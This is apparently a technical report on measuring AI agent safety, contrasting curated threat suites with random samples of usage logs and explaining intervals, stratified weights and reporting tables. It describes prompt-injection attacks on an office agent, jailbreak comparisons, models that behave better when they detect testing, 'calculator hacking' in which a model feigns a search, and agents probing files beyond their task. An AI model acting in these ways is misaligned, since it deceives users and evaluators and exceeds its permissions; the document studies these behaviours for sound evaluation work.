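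A failure in the suite proves only that the system can fail under the conditions of the test, which include the model version, its instructions, its tools and permissions, and the number of attempts. An agent that leaks a password when testers give it full access to a mailbox might not be able to leak it with the access that customers grant.

The scoring also has to be right. Kaur calculates that if a procedure mistakenly reports a harmful output with probability ε, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce such an output by 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5%. But a judge with that error rate would flag about 50 of 1,000 harmless runs, so an evaluator searching many runs should repeat the flagged ones and read the transcripts, since rescoring them with the same judge may only repeat its mistake.

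A test result can prove that harm is possible and still be evidence that it happens less often. Suppose a system fails one of 520 independent tasks, and its true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A rate of 1% would normally produce about five failures. By Kaur's formula, a single failure is about seven times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%, so the result is evidence for the lower rate.

### Rerunning known failures

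After finding a failure, testers can rerun the task whenever the system changes, which software engineers call regression testing. If the agent fails a task that the previous version reliably passed, the developer knows that an old weakness has returned. This assumes the environment and scoring rule have stayed the same, since a change in either could also change the result.

Random variation makes it harder to show that a weakness has gone. If the old version failed a task in 10% of runs, an unchanged system would still pass three runs in a row 73% of the time. It takes 29 runs without a failure to bring that chance below 5%.

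The developer also needs a fair baseline. In the earlier example of selection on outcome, evaluators kept the roughly 40 tasks that the office agent had failed, and the same agent failed only about 23% of them on a second run. A developer who installed a new version between the two runs might credit the new version with the whole improvement. Comparing new runs of both versions on those tasks avoids this mistake.

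Passing the old tasks doesn't establish that the developer fixed the underlying weakness. Frankl and colleagues assume that every fix removes a whole failure region, but they acknowledge that a real fix may remove only the part the tester was looking at. For example, a developer might train the agent to ignore one hidden instruction without making it better at ignoring the same instruction when it is worded differently. Kaur therefore recommends also reporting how consistent the results are when testers reword the prompts, and how often attacks from families held out of the test set succeed.

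### Coverage and the worst case

When a report lists results by threat, readers can see what the testers tried and what they left out. If a suite includes hidden instructions in emails and web pages but none in calendar invitations, its results provide no direct evidence about invitations. To use such a list, readers need definitions clear enough that they can tell which category an attack belongs to.

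A category with one task has had very little testing. If 5% of possible email attacks would succeed, one drawn at random would miss the weakness 95% of the time, and 20 independent draws would all miss it 36% of the time. If the category contains two separate weaknesses, one test can expose at most one of them, as Frankl and colleagues note for software testing.

The suite also sets a lower bound on the worst case. If S is the set of tasks in the suite, T is any larger set that contains them, and pᵢ is the failure probability on task i, then

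highest pᵢ in S ≤ highest pᵢ in T

because adding tasks can't lower the maximum. The claim requires every task in S to belong to T, so an attack that is impossible in deployment can't set a bound for deployment. As before, the evaluator should estimate the highest probability from new runs only.

If the agent fails the worst task in 30 of 50 new runs, the Wilson interval is about 46% to 72%. A customer who can accept at most a 10% failure probability on any attack has enough evidence to reject the agent. A low failure rate on the suite would not justify accepting the agent, because an attack outside the suite might succeed every time. In the CAISI hijacking tests, for example, the strongest new attack succeeded against the same agent far more often than the strongest standard one.

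### How much a clean result is worth

Evaluators often want to cite a curated suite when a system passes every task. How much that result means depends on how an unsafe system would have done on the same tasks. For ordinary software, Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* similarly relates a program's probability of revealing its faults during testing to the trust that successful tests can justify.

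Kaur measures the weight of a clean result with two probabilities. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure succeeds in producing harm from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a success, the odds that the system is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The size of the base-2 logarithm of this factor gives the evidence in *bits*, where each bit in favor of safety halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The rates in the table are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures:

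| Success against an unsafe system (q₁) | Success against an acceptable system (q₀) | Clean campaigns | Evidence | Odds of being unsafe divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 | 15.85 bits | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

The first procedure rarely fails against an unsafe system and often fails against an acceptable one, so one clean campaign is informative. If the system was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable beforehand, a clean campaign lowers the probability that it is unsafe to 10%. The last procedure succeeds equally often against both, so a clean campaign doesn't help tell them apart. A high attack success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a clean campaign informative.

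How many campaigns an evaluator needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the system is unsafe start even, Kaur's decision rule requires those odds to fall to 1 in 100. Two clean campaigns of the first kind reduce them to 1 in 81, which isn't quite enough, and a third reduces them to 1 in 729. A fixed list of prompts can be far less efficient. If each prompt produces harm from an unsafe system 0.1% of the time and from an acceptable one 0.05% of the time, it takes about 4,400 clean prompts to match one such campaign.

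To estimate q₁, evaluators need a *positive control*, a system known to have the weakness. The office agent's developer could train one version to leak passwords and give it to testers without telling them which version they have. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

A small control experiment leaves q₁ very uncertain. If testers succeed in 9 of 10 campaigns against the control, the Wilson interval for q₁ runs from about 60% to 98%. At 60%, with q₀ still at 10%, a clean campaign provides only about 1.2 bits instead of 3.17. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. Evaluators can instead use a cautious upper limit for q₀. With q₁ at 90% and q₀ no higher than 50%, a clean campaign provides at least 2.3 bits.

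The control must also resemble the system under test. A procedure that reliably finds a planted password leak may be poor at finding other weaknesses, so finding nothing in the real system is mainly evidence that it lacks weaknesses like the planted one. If the real system detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the procedure's success rate on the control overstates its chance of finding the real system's weaknesses.

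These calculations count whole campaigns because the messages within an adaptive campaign depend on one another. A tester who wrongly assumes that the agent's weak point is its email tool may send 100 messages based on that assumption, and all of them may fail for the same reason. Counting them as 100 independent campaigns would turn 3.17 bits into 317. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favor. Even separate campaigns may not be fully independent, since two testers who learned their methods from the same teacher might share blind spots.

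### Whether comparisons between systems survive

A threat suite can't estimate a system's failure rate in deployment, and it can also mislead a developer about which of two systems is safer. Even when both systems face the same tasks, bias in the task selection does not cancel out of the comparison if the systems have different strengths.

Suppose system A fails on 10% of threats of type 1 and 40% of threats of type 2, while system B fails on 20% of both:

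| Share of threats that are type 1 | System A's failure rate | System B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 20% |
| 67% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% | 20% |

B would look safer on a suite with equal numbers of each type, but A is safer wherever type 1 makes up more than two thirds of the threats.

A ranking holds under every mix only if one system is at least as good as the other in every category. To see why, let aₖ and bₖ be the two systems' failure rates in category k, and wₖ that category's share of the threats. The overall difference is

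Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)

If A is at least as good in every category, no term is positive, so the sum can't be positive. If A is worse in even one category, a mix made up mostly of that category will put B ahead. When the shares are unknown, the difference can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest category differences, here from 10 points in A's favor to 20 points in B's.

Both situations occur in the joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. In Singapore's environment, Model B had a higher share of fully safe runs than Models A and C on both institutes' tasks, so it would stay first under any weighting of the two sets. Model C did slightly better than Model A on Singapore's tasks (55.0% against 51.7%) but worse on Korea's (36.5% against 46.4%). Model C would therefore rank above Model A only if Singapore's tasks had more than three quarters of the weight. These rankings apply to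 the two sets as written, and with so few tasks they might not hold for new ones.

The categories also have to be narrow enough. If type 1 includes both emails and web pages, A may be better than B at one and worse at the other, and a different mix within type 1 could then reverse the result. But narrower categories contain fewer tasks, so their results are noisier. Suppose A's true failure rate is 15% and B's is 20% in each of ten categories, and each system attempts 50 tasks per category, with all results independent. There is about a 90% chance that A will look worse than B in at least one category. An evaluator shouldn't reject a ranking because of one small reversal, but needs intervals for each category before claiming that the ranking holds in all of them.

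Comparing two systems fairly requires a judge that misses successful attacks at the same rate on both and wrongly flags failed attacks at the same rate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates can still be 46% and 60%. This could happen if the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, but recognizes 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

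Comparisons between attack methods need the same care. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each prompt and scored the one that looked most harmful, but for the second they generated only one. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran the original prompts 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, 83% of the prompts produced at least one successful response.

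## Obtaining an estimate for the population

To estimate how often an office agent will fail in use, an evaluator needs tasks that come from that use. The strongest design is to draw them at random from usage logs. An evaluator can also oversample dangerous requests and correct for it, or reweight an existing suite, but these designs need more assumptions.

### Choosing what to sample from a log

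A log contains messages, sessions and users, and the failure rate depends on which of these the evaluator counts. Suppose 900 users send the office agent one request each in a month, and 100 users send 91 each, for a total of 10,000. The agent fails 1% of the occasional users' requests and 0.1% of the heavy users'. Its failure rate is 0.18% per request but 0.91% when averaged over users, because most users are occasional. About 1.8% of users experience at least one failure during the month.

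A random sample of requests estimates the rate per request. To estimate the average user's rate, the evaluator would draw users at random and then one request from each. Drawing whole sessions is often convenient, since a request may make no sense without the messages before it. But the requests in a session then form a task family, and the interval has to account for this grouping.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they measure the share of views that go to content violating a policy rather than the share of posts that violate it, because some posts get many views and others get none.

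All the requests from the thousand busiest customers are not a random sample, though they would be simpler to collect. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) compared ways of choosing websites to estimate how many have a given security problem. It excluded "top N" lists from part of the analysis because they don't give an unbiased estimate for the whole population. Random, systematic and stratified samples all worked well for both common and rare problems, although the rare ones required more data.

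### OpenAI's evaluations from production traffic

Since late 2025, OpenAI has published two kinds of evaluation based on real conversations, and only one of them estimates a rate in use. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card reports results on the other kind, Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent challenging cases from real use. OpenAI built these benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, which is selection on outcome. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card warns that the benchmarks' error rates don't represent average traffic.

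The other kind uses a random sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw user messages uniformly at random from conversations with a released model. They keep each conversation up to that message, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. Another language model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, they check the forecast by running the same grader on the new model's real traffic.

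The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. Its sampling frame includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, Enterprise accounts, employees, the coding agent Codex, requests from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. A model that mostly misbehaves when it reads attachments would therefore look better in this sample than in real use.

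Privacy also limits how evaluators can check their graders. Usually, people read some of the flagged conversations, which exposes users' messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) suggests using synthetic conversations and outside datasets instead, but warns that a grader's probabilities may not stay accurate on real traffic.

The random sample was a much better guide to changes in real use than the difficult prompts. When the real rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Improvement on the difficult prompts could also be much larger than in real use. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real traffic fell only from 13.2 to 11.4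 per 100,000 replies.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat it in 8. The researchers froze these forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's production results, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

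### The gap between replayed and live use

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because at the actual rate, the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment would have produced about 70 cases instead of three or four.

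To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic, which removes any change in what users ask. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects its replay software was the main problem and has since changed it.

A replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a live user would respond to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

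A long time window covers more seasons and uses, but recent traffic is usually closer to what the new model will receive. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. The researchers therefore think recent traffic might have served them better, though changes to the models' instructions during deployment make the comparison uncertain.

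Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on the outside world. The office agent would need its mailbox as it was when the request arrived, and an unreleased agent with access to the live mailbox could do real damage. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model, asked to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost an even split, when the simulator could also use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. This result doesn't prove that failure rates will match, but GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates in its replayed sessions were also similar to the real ones.

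Replays of real conversations also look less like tests. A detector classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the production rate.

Outside researchers usually can't sample a company's logs. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better, which is more accurate than guessing but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

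### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even a large random sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed a way to forecast such failures from smaller samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each query the probability p that a reply to it would be harmful. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still have a small p. They then extrapolate how the highest values of p grow as the number of queries increases. Let ψ = −log(−log p), and let 1/n be the share of queries that score at least ψ. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

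log(1/n) = aψ + b

The parameters a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the sample. The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is at least 0.1% for the riskiest 1 in 100 queries and at least 1% for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, p will be about 4.6% at 1 in 10,000 and 13% at 1 in 100,000.

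To test the method, the researchers had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

This method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It can extrapolate from a sample of a usage log to a larger volume of similar traffic, but it can't use a hand-written suite to forecast results for ordinary users. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies.

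Estimating a tiny p for even one query can require thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling* to reduce that number. The researchers alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful replies more often, then sample replies from the altered model. Each reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of p for the original model, provided that the altered model can produce every reply the original can. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

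They also showed that sampling one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. To turn such probabilities into a population rate, an evaluator would still need to know how often users send each request.

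### Oversampling the dangerous strata

A random sample of 1,500 requests would contain only one or two from a category that makes up 0.1% of traffic. An evaluator who wants to study that category can divide the log into *strata* and draw a separate random sample from each. The weighted estimate of the population rate is

Σ wₕ × fₕ/nₕ

where wₕ is stratum h's share of traffic, nₕ is the number of tasks drawn from it and fₕ is the number that failed. In this example, the agent runs each task once:

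| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution to the population rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 95% | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0 points |
| Requests involving sensitive data | 4.9% | 6 of 300 | 2% | 0.098 points |
| Requests with hidden instructions | 0.1% | 60 of 200 | 30% | 0.030 points |

The weighted rate is 0.128%. Dividing the 66 failures by all 1,500 tasks gives 4.4%, about 34 times as high, because the evaluator deliberately included a much larger share of dangerous requests than users send.

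The usual formula for the variance of the weighted rate is

Σ wₕ² × p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)/nₕ, where p̂ₕ = fₕ/nₕ

The calculated margin here is about 0.08 points, which is much too small because ordinary requests, none of which failed, add nothing to the estimated variance. But 1,000 tasks without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.30%. Ordinary requests make up 95% of traffic, so they could add up to 0.28 points to the population rate, more than twice the estimate. Adding those points to the estimate gives about 0.41%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two strata.

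Drawing more hidden-instruction requests would therefore hardly improve the population estimate, because their sampling error contributes only about 0.006 points to the margin. But if the evaluator tested 10,000 ordinary requests and found no failures, that stratum's possible contribution would fall from 0.28 points to 0.03.

Neyman allocation, a standard rule, makes each stratum's sample size proportional to wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is a guess at the stratum's failure rate. If the evaluator guesses 0.01% for ordinary requests and keeps 2% and 30% for the others, the rule divides 1,500 tasks into about 847, 612 and 41. The larger sample of 200 hidden-instruction requests is still useful for measuring that stratum's own failure rate, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%.

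The best allocation also depends on how much each failure counts. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, studies a loss that gives rare cases extra weight in proportion to their rarity. For that loss, taking equal samples from each class is a better default than sampling in proportion to class size. An evaluator estimating total harm might likewise give more weight to leaked passwords than to badly worded emails, but the result would no longer be a failure rate.

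### Using a risk score to choose tasks

Evaluators can estimate a population value without fixed strata if they know each task's chance of selection. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give every post a weight that increases with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. They draw posts with probabilities proportional to these weights, then divide each sampled post's contribution by its selection probability. A small constant in the formula keeps every probability above zero, so even a post scored as harmless can enter the sample. Pinterest has run this system daily for over a year.

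The risk score affects only how efficient the sample is. If it is high for the wrong posts, the interval is usually wider, but the reweighting still prevents bias. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this approach with fixed strata to protect against poorly calibrated risk scores.

Scoring errors are a more serious problem, because the rarest failures are the easiest to drown out. Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true rate, r is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. If θ is 0.128%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%, the measured rate is about 0.215%, and nearly half the flagged cases are mistakes. If the evaluator knows r and f, the corrected rate is

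θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

which returns 0.128%. Estimating an f this small requires checking many harmless cases, preferably from the same random sample.

In the office agent's stratified sample, one mistaken flag among the 1,000 ordinary requests would add 0.095 percentage points, raising the estimate from 0.13% to 0.22%. A mistaken flag among the hidden-instruction requests would add only 0.0005 points. An evaluator should therefore check flagged ordinary requests especially carefully. Mistaken flags can also affect comparisons between models. According to the commentary *GPT-5.5 The System Card* (2026), OpenAI measured more overconfident answers from GPT-5.5 on production-like traffic and thinks a difference in false positives between models may be the reason.

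### Hand-written tasks inside a stratum

The weights correct only the mix of strata, so the estimate can still be wrong if the tasks within a stratum are unrepresentative. Suppose someone writes the 1,000 ordinary requests by hand and makes them all clear and complete. The agent passes every one but fails 0.5% of real ordinary requests, which are often vague. The true population failure rate is then about 0.60%, but the calculation still gives 0.13%, and the cautious figure of 0.41% is also too low.

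Singh shows that using a fixed rule to choose one typical task from each group of similar requests also does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. The evaluator has to either draw tasks at random within each group or defend the assumption that the chosen tasks have the same failure rate as the rest.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined packages of instructions published for AI agents. Of 31,132 packages, 11.5% included scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of the sample they studied for vulnerabilities. To match the population, each package with scripts gets a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each of the others gets 0.885/0.60, or 1.48. The researchers multiply this by a second weight for the package's marketplace. The result is exact if the two marketplaces have the same share of packages with scripts as each other, both in the population and in the sample. Otherwise, each combination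 of marketplace and script status needs its own weight.

*Context as a Resource* (2026) uses weights to estimate results for a 150-task benchmark from 60 of its tasks. In one group, the researchers kept all ten pairs of tasks that conflict but only two of the ten pairs that don't, so each of those two pairs gets a weight of five. To avoid choosing tasks by hand, they ranked them by a hash, a fixed calculation that gives each task an effectively random number. However, they also tried to include as many software projects as possible, which may have changed some tasks' chances of selection. Even with perfect weights, the estimate would describe only the 150 tasks, not the work that users give an agent.

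### Reweighting an existing suite

If new sampling is too expensive, an evaluator can combine an old suite with usage data. The office agent's earlier suite had 90 adversarial tasks and 10 ordinary ones, while adversarial tasks made up 1% of the month's work. If the agent fails 27 of the adversarial tasks and none of the ordinary ones, the reweighted rate is

0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.3%

which is close to the true rate of about 0.4%. But it depends almost entirely on ten tasks. The exact upper bound for ten clean tasks is 26%, and ordinary requests make up 99% of the work, so the population rate could also be about 26%.

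A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σ aᵢ)²/Σ aᵢ², where aᵢ is the weight of task i. The suite has 100 tasks, but its effective sample size is about 10.

The estimate also requires the suite to include every kind of task in the population. If the suite has no calendar requests, the evaluator cannot estimate their failure rate by weighting the other tasks. Angell and colleagues need a similar condition for replies, since their altered model must be able to produce every reply the original can. The evaluator also has to know each category's share of real use and believe that the suite's tasks are exchangeable with real ones in the same category. The evaluator can get the shares from a log, but has to judge whether hand-written tasks are exchangeable with real ones.

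Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the shares but can limit how far they differ. Let P(x) be the probability of task x in the population, Q(x) its probability in the source of the suite, and h(x) the system's failure probability on it. If P(x) is never more than W times Q(x), then

Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ W × Σ Q(x)h(x)

This is the earlier bound for systems with no observed failures, with W in place of k. There, a limit of 10 raised the upper bound from 0.57% to 5.7%. To bring the population bound back to 0.57%, the evaluator would need about 5,200 tasks with no failures instead of 520.

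If the limit W holds for all but at most 2% of the population, the evaluator adds two percentage points to the upper bound, as though the system failed every task in that 2%. The bound then becomes 7.7%.

Knowing the actual shares is far more useful than knowing only W. In the suite of 90 adversarial and 10 ordinary tasks, ordinary tasks are 9.9 times as common in the month's work as in the suite. Multiplying the suite's 27% failure rate by 9.9 gives a bound of 267%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%. The bound also assumes that the evaluator drew the tasks at random from Q. For a hand-written suite, Q would be an imagined collection of similar tasks, so the evaluator would have to defend both the random draw and the value of W.

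### Sampling systems instead of tasks

Some studies concern AI agents in general and therefore also need a population of agents. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) adapts the cohort study, a medical method in which researchers follow a group of people and record what happens to them. Jiang and Colditz chose model developers roughly in proportion to their estimated share of use and added models of different sizes. This gave them nine models from five developers.

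In their safety study, 200 agents built on these models each completed the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The researchers recorded *probing*, which means going beyond the assignment, for example by opening files outside the task folder. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks (18%), and 36% of the agents did so at least once.

Choosing developers by their share of use makes the agents more representative, but not the 18 tasks, which the researchers fixed in advance. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how often agents probe in ordinary work. Jiang and Colditz agree that their results don't show how deployed agents behave. The 200 agents also represent only nine models, so a claim about models in general would rest on a small sample. A study could sample both agents and tasks, for instance by drawing each agent's tasks from its users' logs.

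### Whether attacks have a population

Everything so far assumes that users' requests don't depend on the system receiving them. But attackers change their requests when an attack fails. If a new agent ignores instructions in emails, an attacker may put them in calendar invitations instead, so the mix of attacks depends on the agent under test. Two agents may therefore not share a population of attack messages.

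Evaluators can define a population in different ways. Lago and colleagues argue that evaluators of AI judge panels answer different questions when they use a fixed list of recorded verdicts than when they use a probability distribution that generates new ones, even if the numbers look alike. For attacks, an evaluator might use logged attacks or a specified model of the attacker, or might define no population and consider only the worst case.

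**Logged attacks** are real, and the log shows how often each kind occurred. A company can sample from them directly to measure how well last month's defenses worked. But a log identifies only the attacks that someone noticed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the company detects 90% of the failed ones but only 30% of the successful ones. Its log then shows 810 failures and 30 successes, a success rate of 3.6% instead of 10%. Logged attacks are also less suitable for testing a new agent, because the attackers wrote them for the old one.

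Outside researchers rarely have even this evidence. Without a large public corpus of real attack traffic, they can't measure how common each attack is or check whether a suite meets Kaur's condition that test inputs must represent those in deployment. To estimate success rates, they would need the corpus to include failed attempts as well as successes, and to record which system each attacker faced.

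With **a specified attacker model**, the evaluator doesn't need a log and instead estimates the success rate under a stated threat model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Kaur similarly treats a measured harm rate as depending on how testers try to produce harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, as well as the model. Jones and colleagues used a simple attacker of this kind, a language model that wrote dangerous requests.

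An evaluator can account for attackers' adaptation by sampling whole campaigns instead of individual messages. For example, twenty testers might each get one day to pursue the same goal and be free to react to what the agent does. This allows a fair comparison of two agents, since each faces attackers with the same skills and resources even if the messages differ. The results support a claim about real attackers only if those attackers resemble the testers.

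Small changes in the attacker model can change the result. In one example derived from Lago and colleagues' formulas, 70% of a population of honest judges support a decision, and an attacker controls 20% of the places. Support falls to 56% if the attacker takes those places at random, but to 50%, no longer a majority, if the attacker replaces only supporters. Lago and colleagues conclude that no single percentage of hostile judges is safe in every setting.

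**The worst case** can be reported without knowing how often each attack occurs. It is more useful than an average against an attacker who finds the best method and reuses it, but testing gives only a lower limit on it. Similarly, *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) notes that the number of vulnerabilities found in a search can't be turned into a fraction of all that exist without a complete list or a sampling frame.

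The attacker model is usually the best starting point for estimating attacks in deployment, but it still needs an outside figure for how often such attackers appear. Suppose testers given one day per campaign succeed 30% of the time, and the company expects between 5 and 500 comparable campaigns a year. The expected number of successful attacks is then between 1.5 and 150 a year. Running more test campaigns would make the 30% estimate more precise, but only evidence about real attackers could narrow the hundredfold range.

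## Reporting threat-suite results and population estimates separately

A sample from a usage log supports an estimate of how often an agent fails in use, while a threat suite supports statements about particular attacks. Readers who see both results in one table tend to compare them or add them up, even though they measure different things. Evaluators can make this mistake less likely by publishing two tables with different fields and stating the claim each result supports next to it.

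### The population table

Readers need enough information to repeat the draw and recalculate the estimate. For the office agent's stratified sample of 1,500 requests, the table might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All requests to the agent in March |
| Sampling frame | The March usage log, which omits customers who switched logging off |
| Dates | Requests from March 1 to 31; test runs from April 6 to 10 |
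| Sampling rule | Random draw within each stratum: 1,000 ordinary requests, 300 involving sensitive data, 200 with hidden instructions |
| Weights | 95%, 4.9% and 0.1%, the strata's shares of the log |
| Tasks and families | 1,500 tasks from 1,500 different sessions, one run each |
| Failures | 0, 6 and 60 |
| Estimate | 0.13% of requests |
| Interval | 95% upper limit of 0.65% |
| Sentence it supports | "The agent fails an estimated 0.13% of requests like those in the March log, and the rate could be as high as 0.65%." |

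Most of the gap between the estimate and the upper limit comes from the ordinary requests, none of which failed. To calculate the overall limit, the evaluator finds an exact upper limit for each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share of traffic and adds up the results. Each stratum's limit has 98.3% confidence, so that all three hold together at least 95% of the time.

The sentence refers to the log and not to all customers, because those who switched logging off may use the agent differently.

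### The threat-suite table

The second table has a row for each threat and no total:

| Threat | Source and selection rule | Conditions | Seen by the developer? | Failures | 95% interval for repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to send a password outside the company | Red team wrote it and kept it because the previous version failed | Full mailbox access; attacker edits one page | No | 30 of 50 runs | 46% to 72% |
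| An email tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details | All 12 payment tasks in a public benchmark | Payment tool on; one email per attack | Yes | 0 of 120 runs (12 tasks, ten runs each) | 0% to 2.5% |
| A calendar invitation asks for personnel files | The only real attack of this kind that a customer reported | Read access to personnel files | Yes, after the report | 3 of 10 runs | 11% to 60% |

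The evaluator should state with the table that the intervals cover only further runs of the listed tasks under the same conditions. In the second row, 2.5% is an upper limit on the average failure rate across the 12 tasks. One task could still have a much higher rate, since an agent that fails a task 20% of the time has an 11% chance of no failures in ten runs.

Readers need the selection rule to judge how far each result generalizes. The red team kept the password task because an earlier version of the agent had failed it, so the 30 failures don't show how the agent handles hidden instructions on web pages in general. Whether the developer had seen a task matters most when the agent passes, because the developer may have trained the agent on that task. This applies to the public payment tasks, which the agent passed.

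The first row supports the sentence "With full mailbox access, this version sent a password outside the company in 30 of 50 runs of one red-team task." The second row supports the sentence "This version passed all ten runs of each of 12 public payment tasks, which its developer had seen."

### Rules for quoting the results

An evaluator should never average the two tables, or even the rows of the threat-suite table. The three rows above contain 33 failures in 180 runs, or 18%. If the testers had run the password task 500 times instead of 50 and seen the same failure rate, the total would be 303 failures in 630 runs, or 48%, even though the agent would be no more dangerous. Averaging the 18% with the population estimate of 0.13% gives about 9%, which isn't an estimate of any meaningful failure rate.

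A threat-suite rate should also never appear next to a traffic volume, because readers will multiply them. Multiplying a population rate by a volume is fine. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* put that figure beside ChatGPT's 800 million users, which implies about 1.2 million people a week.

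The same OpenAI post reported that an updated model gave the desired response 91% of the time on a test of more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so multiplying the remaining 9% by the 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000, doesn't estimate how many of them receive a bad response each week.

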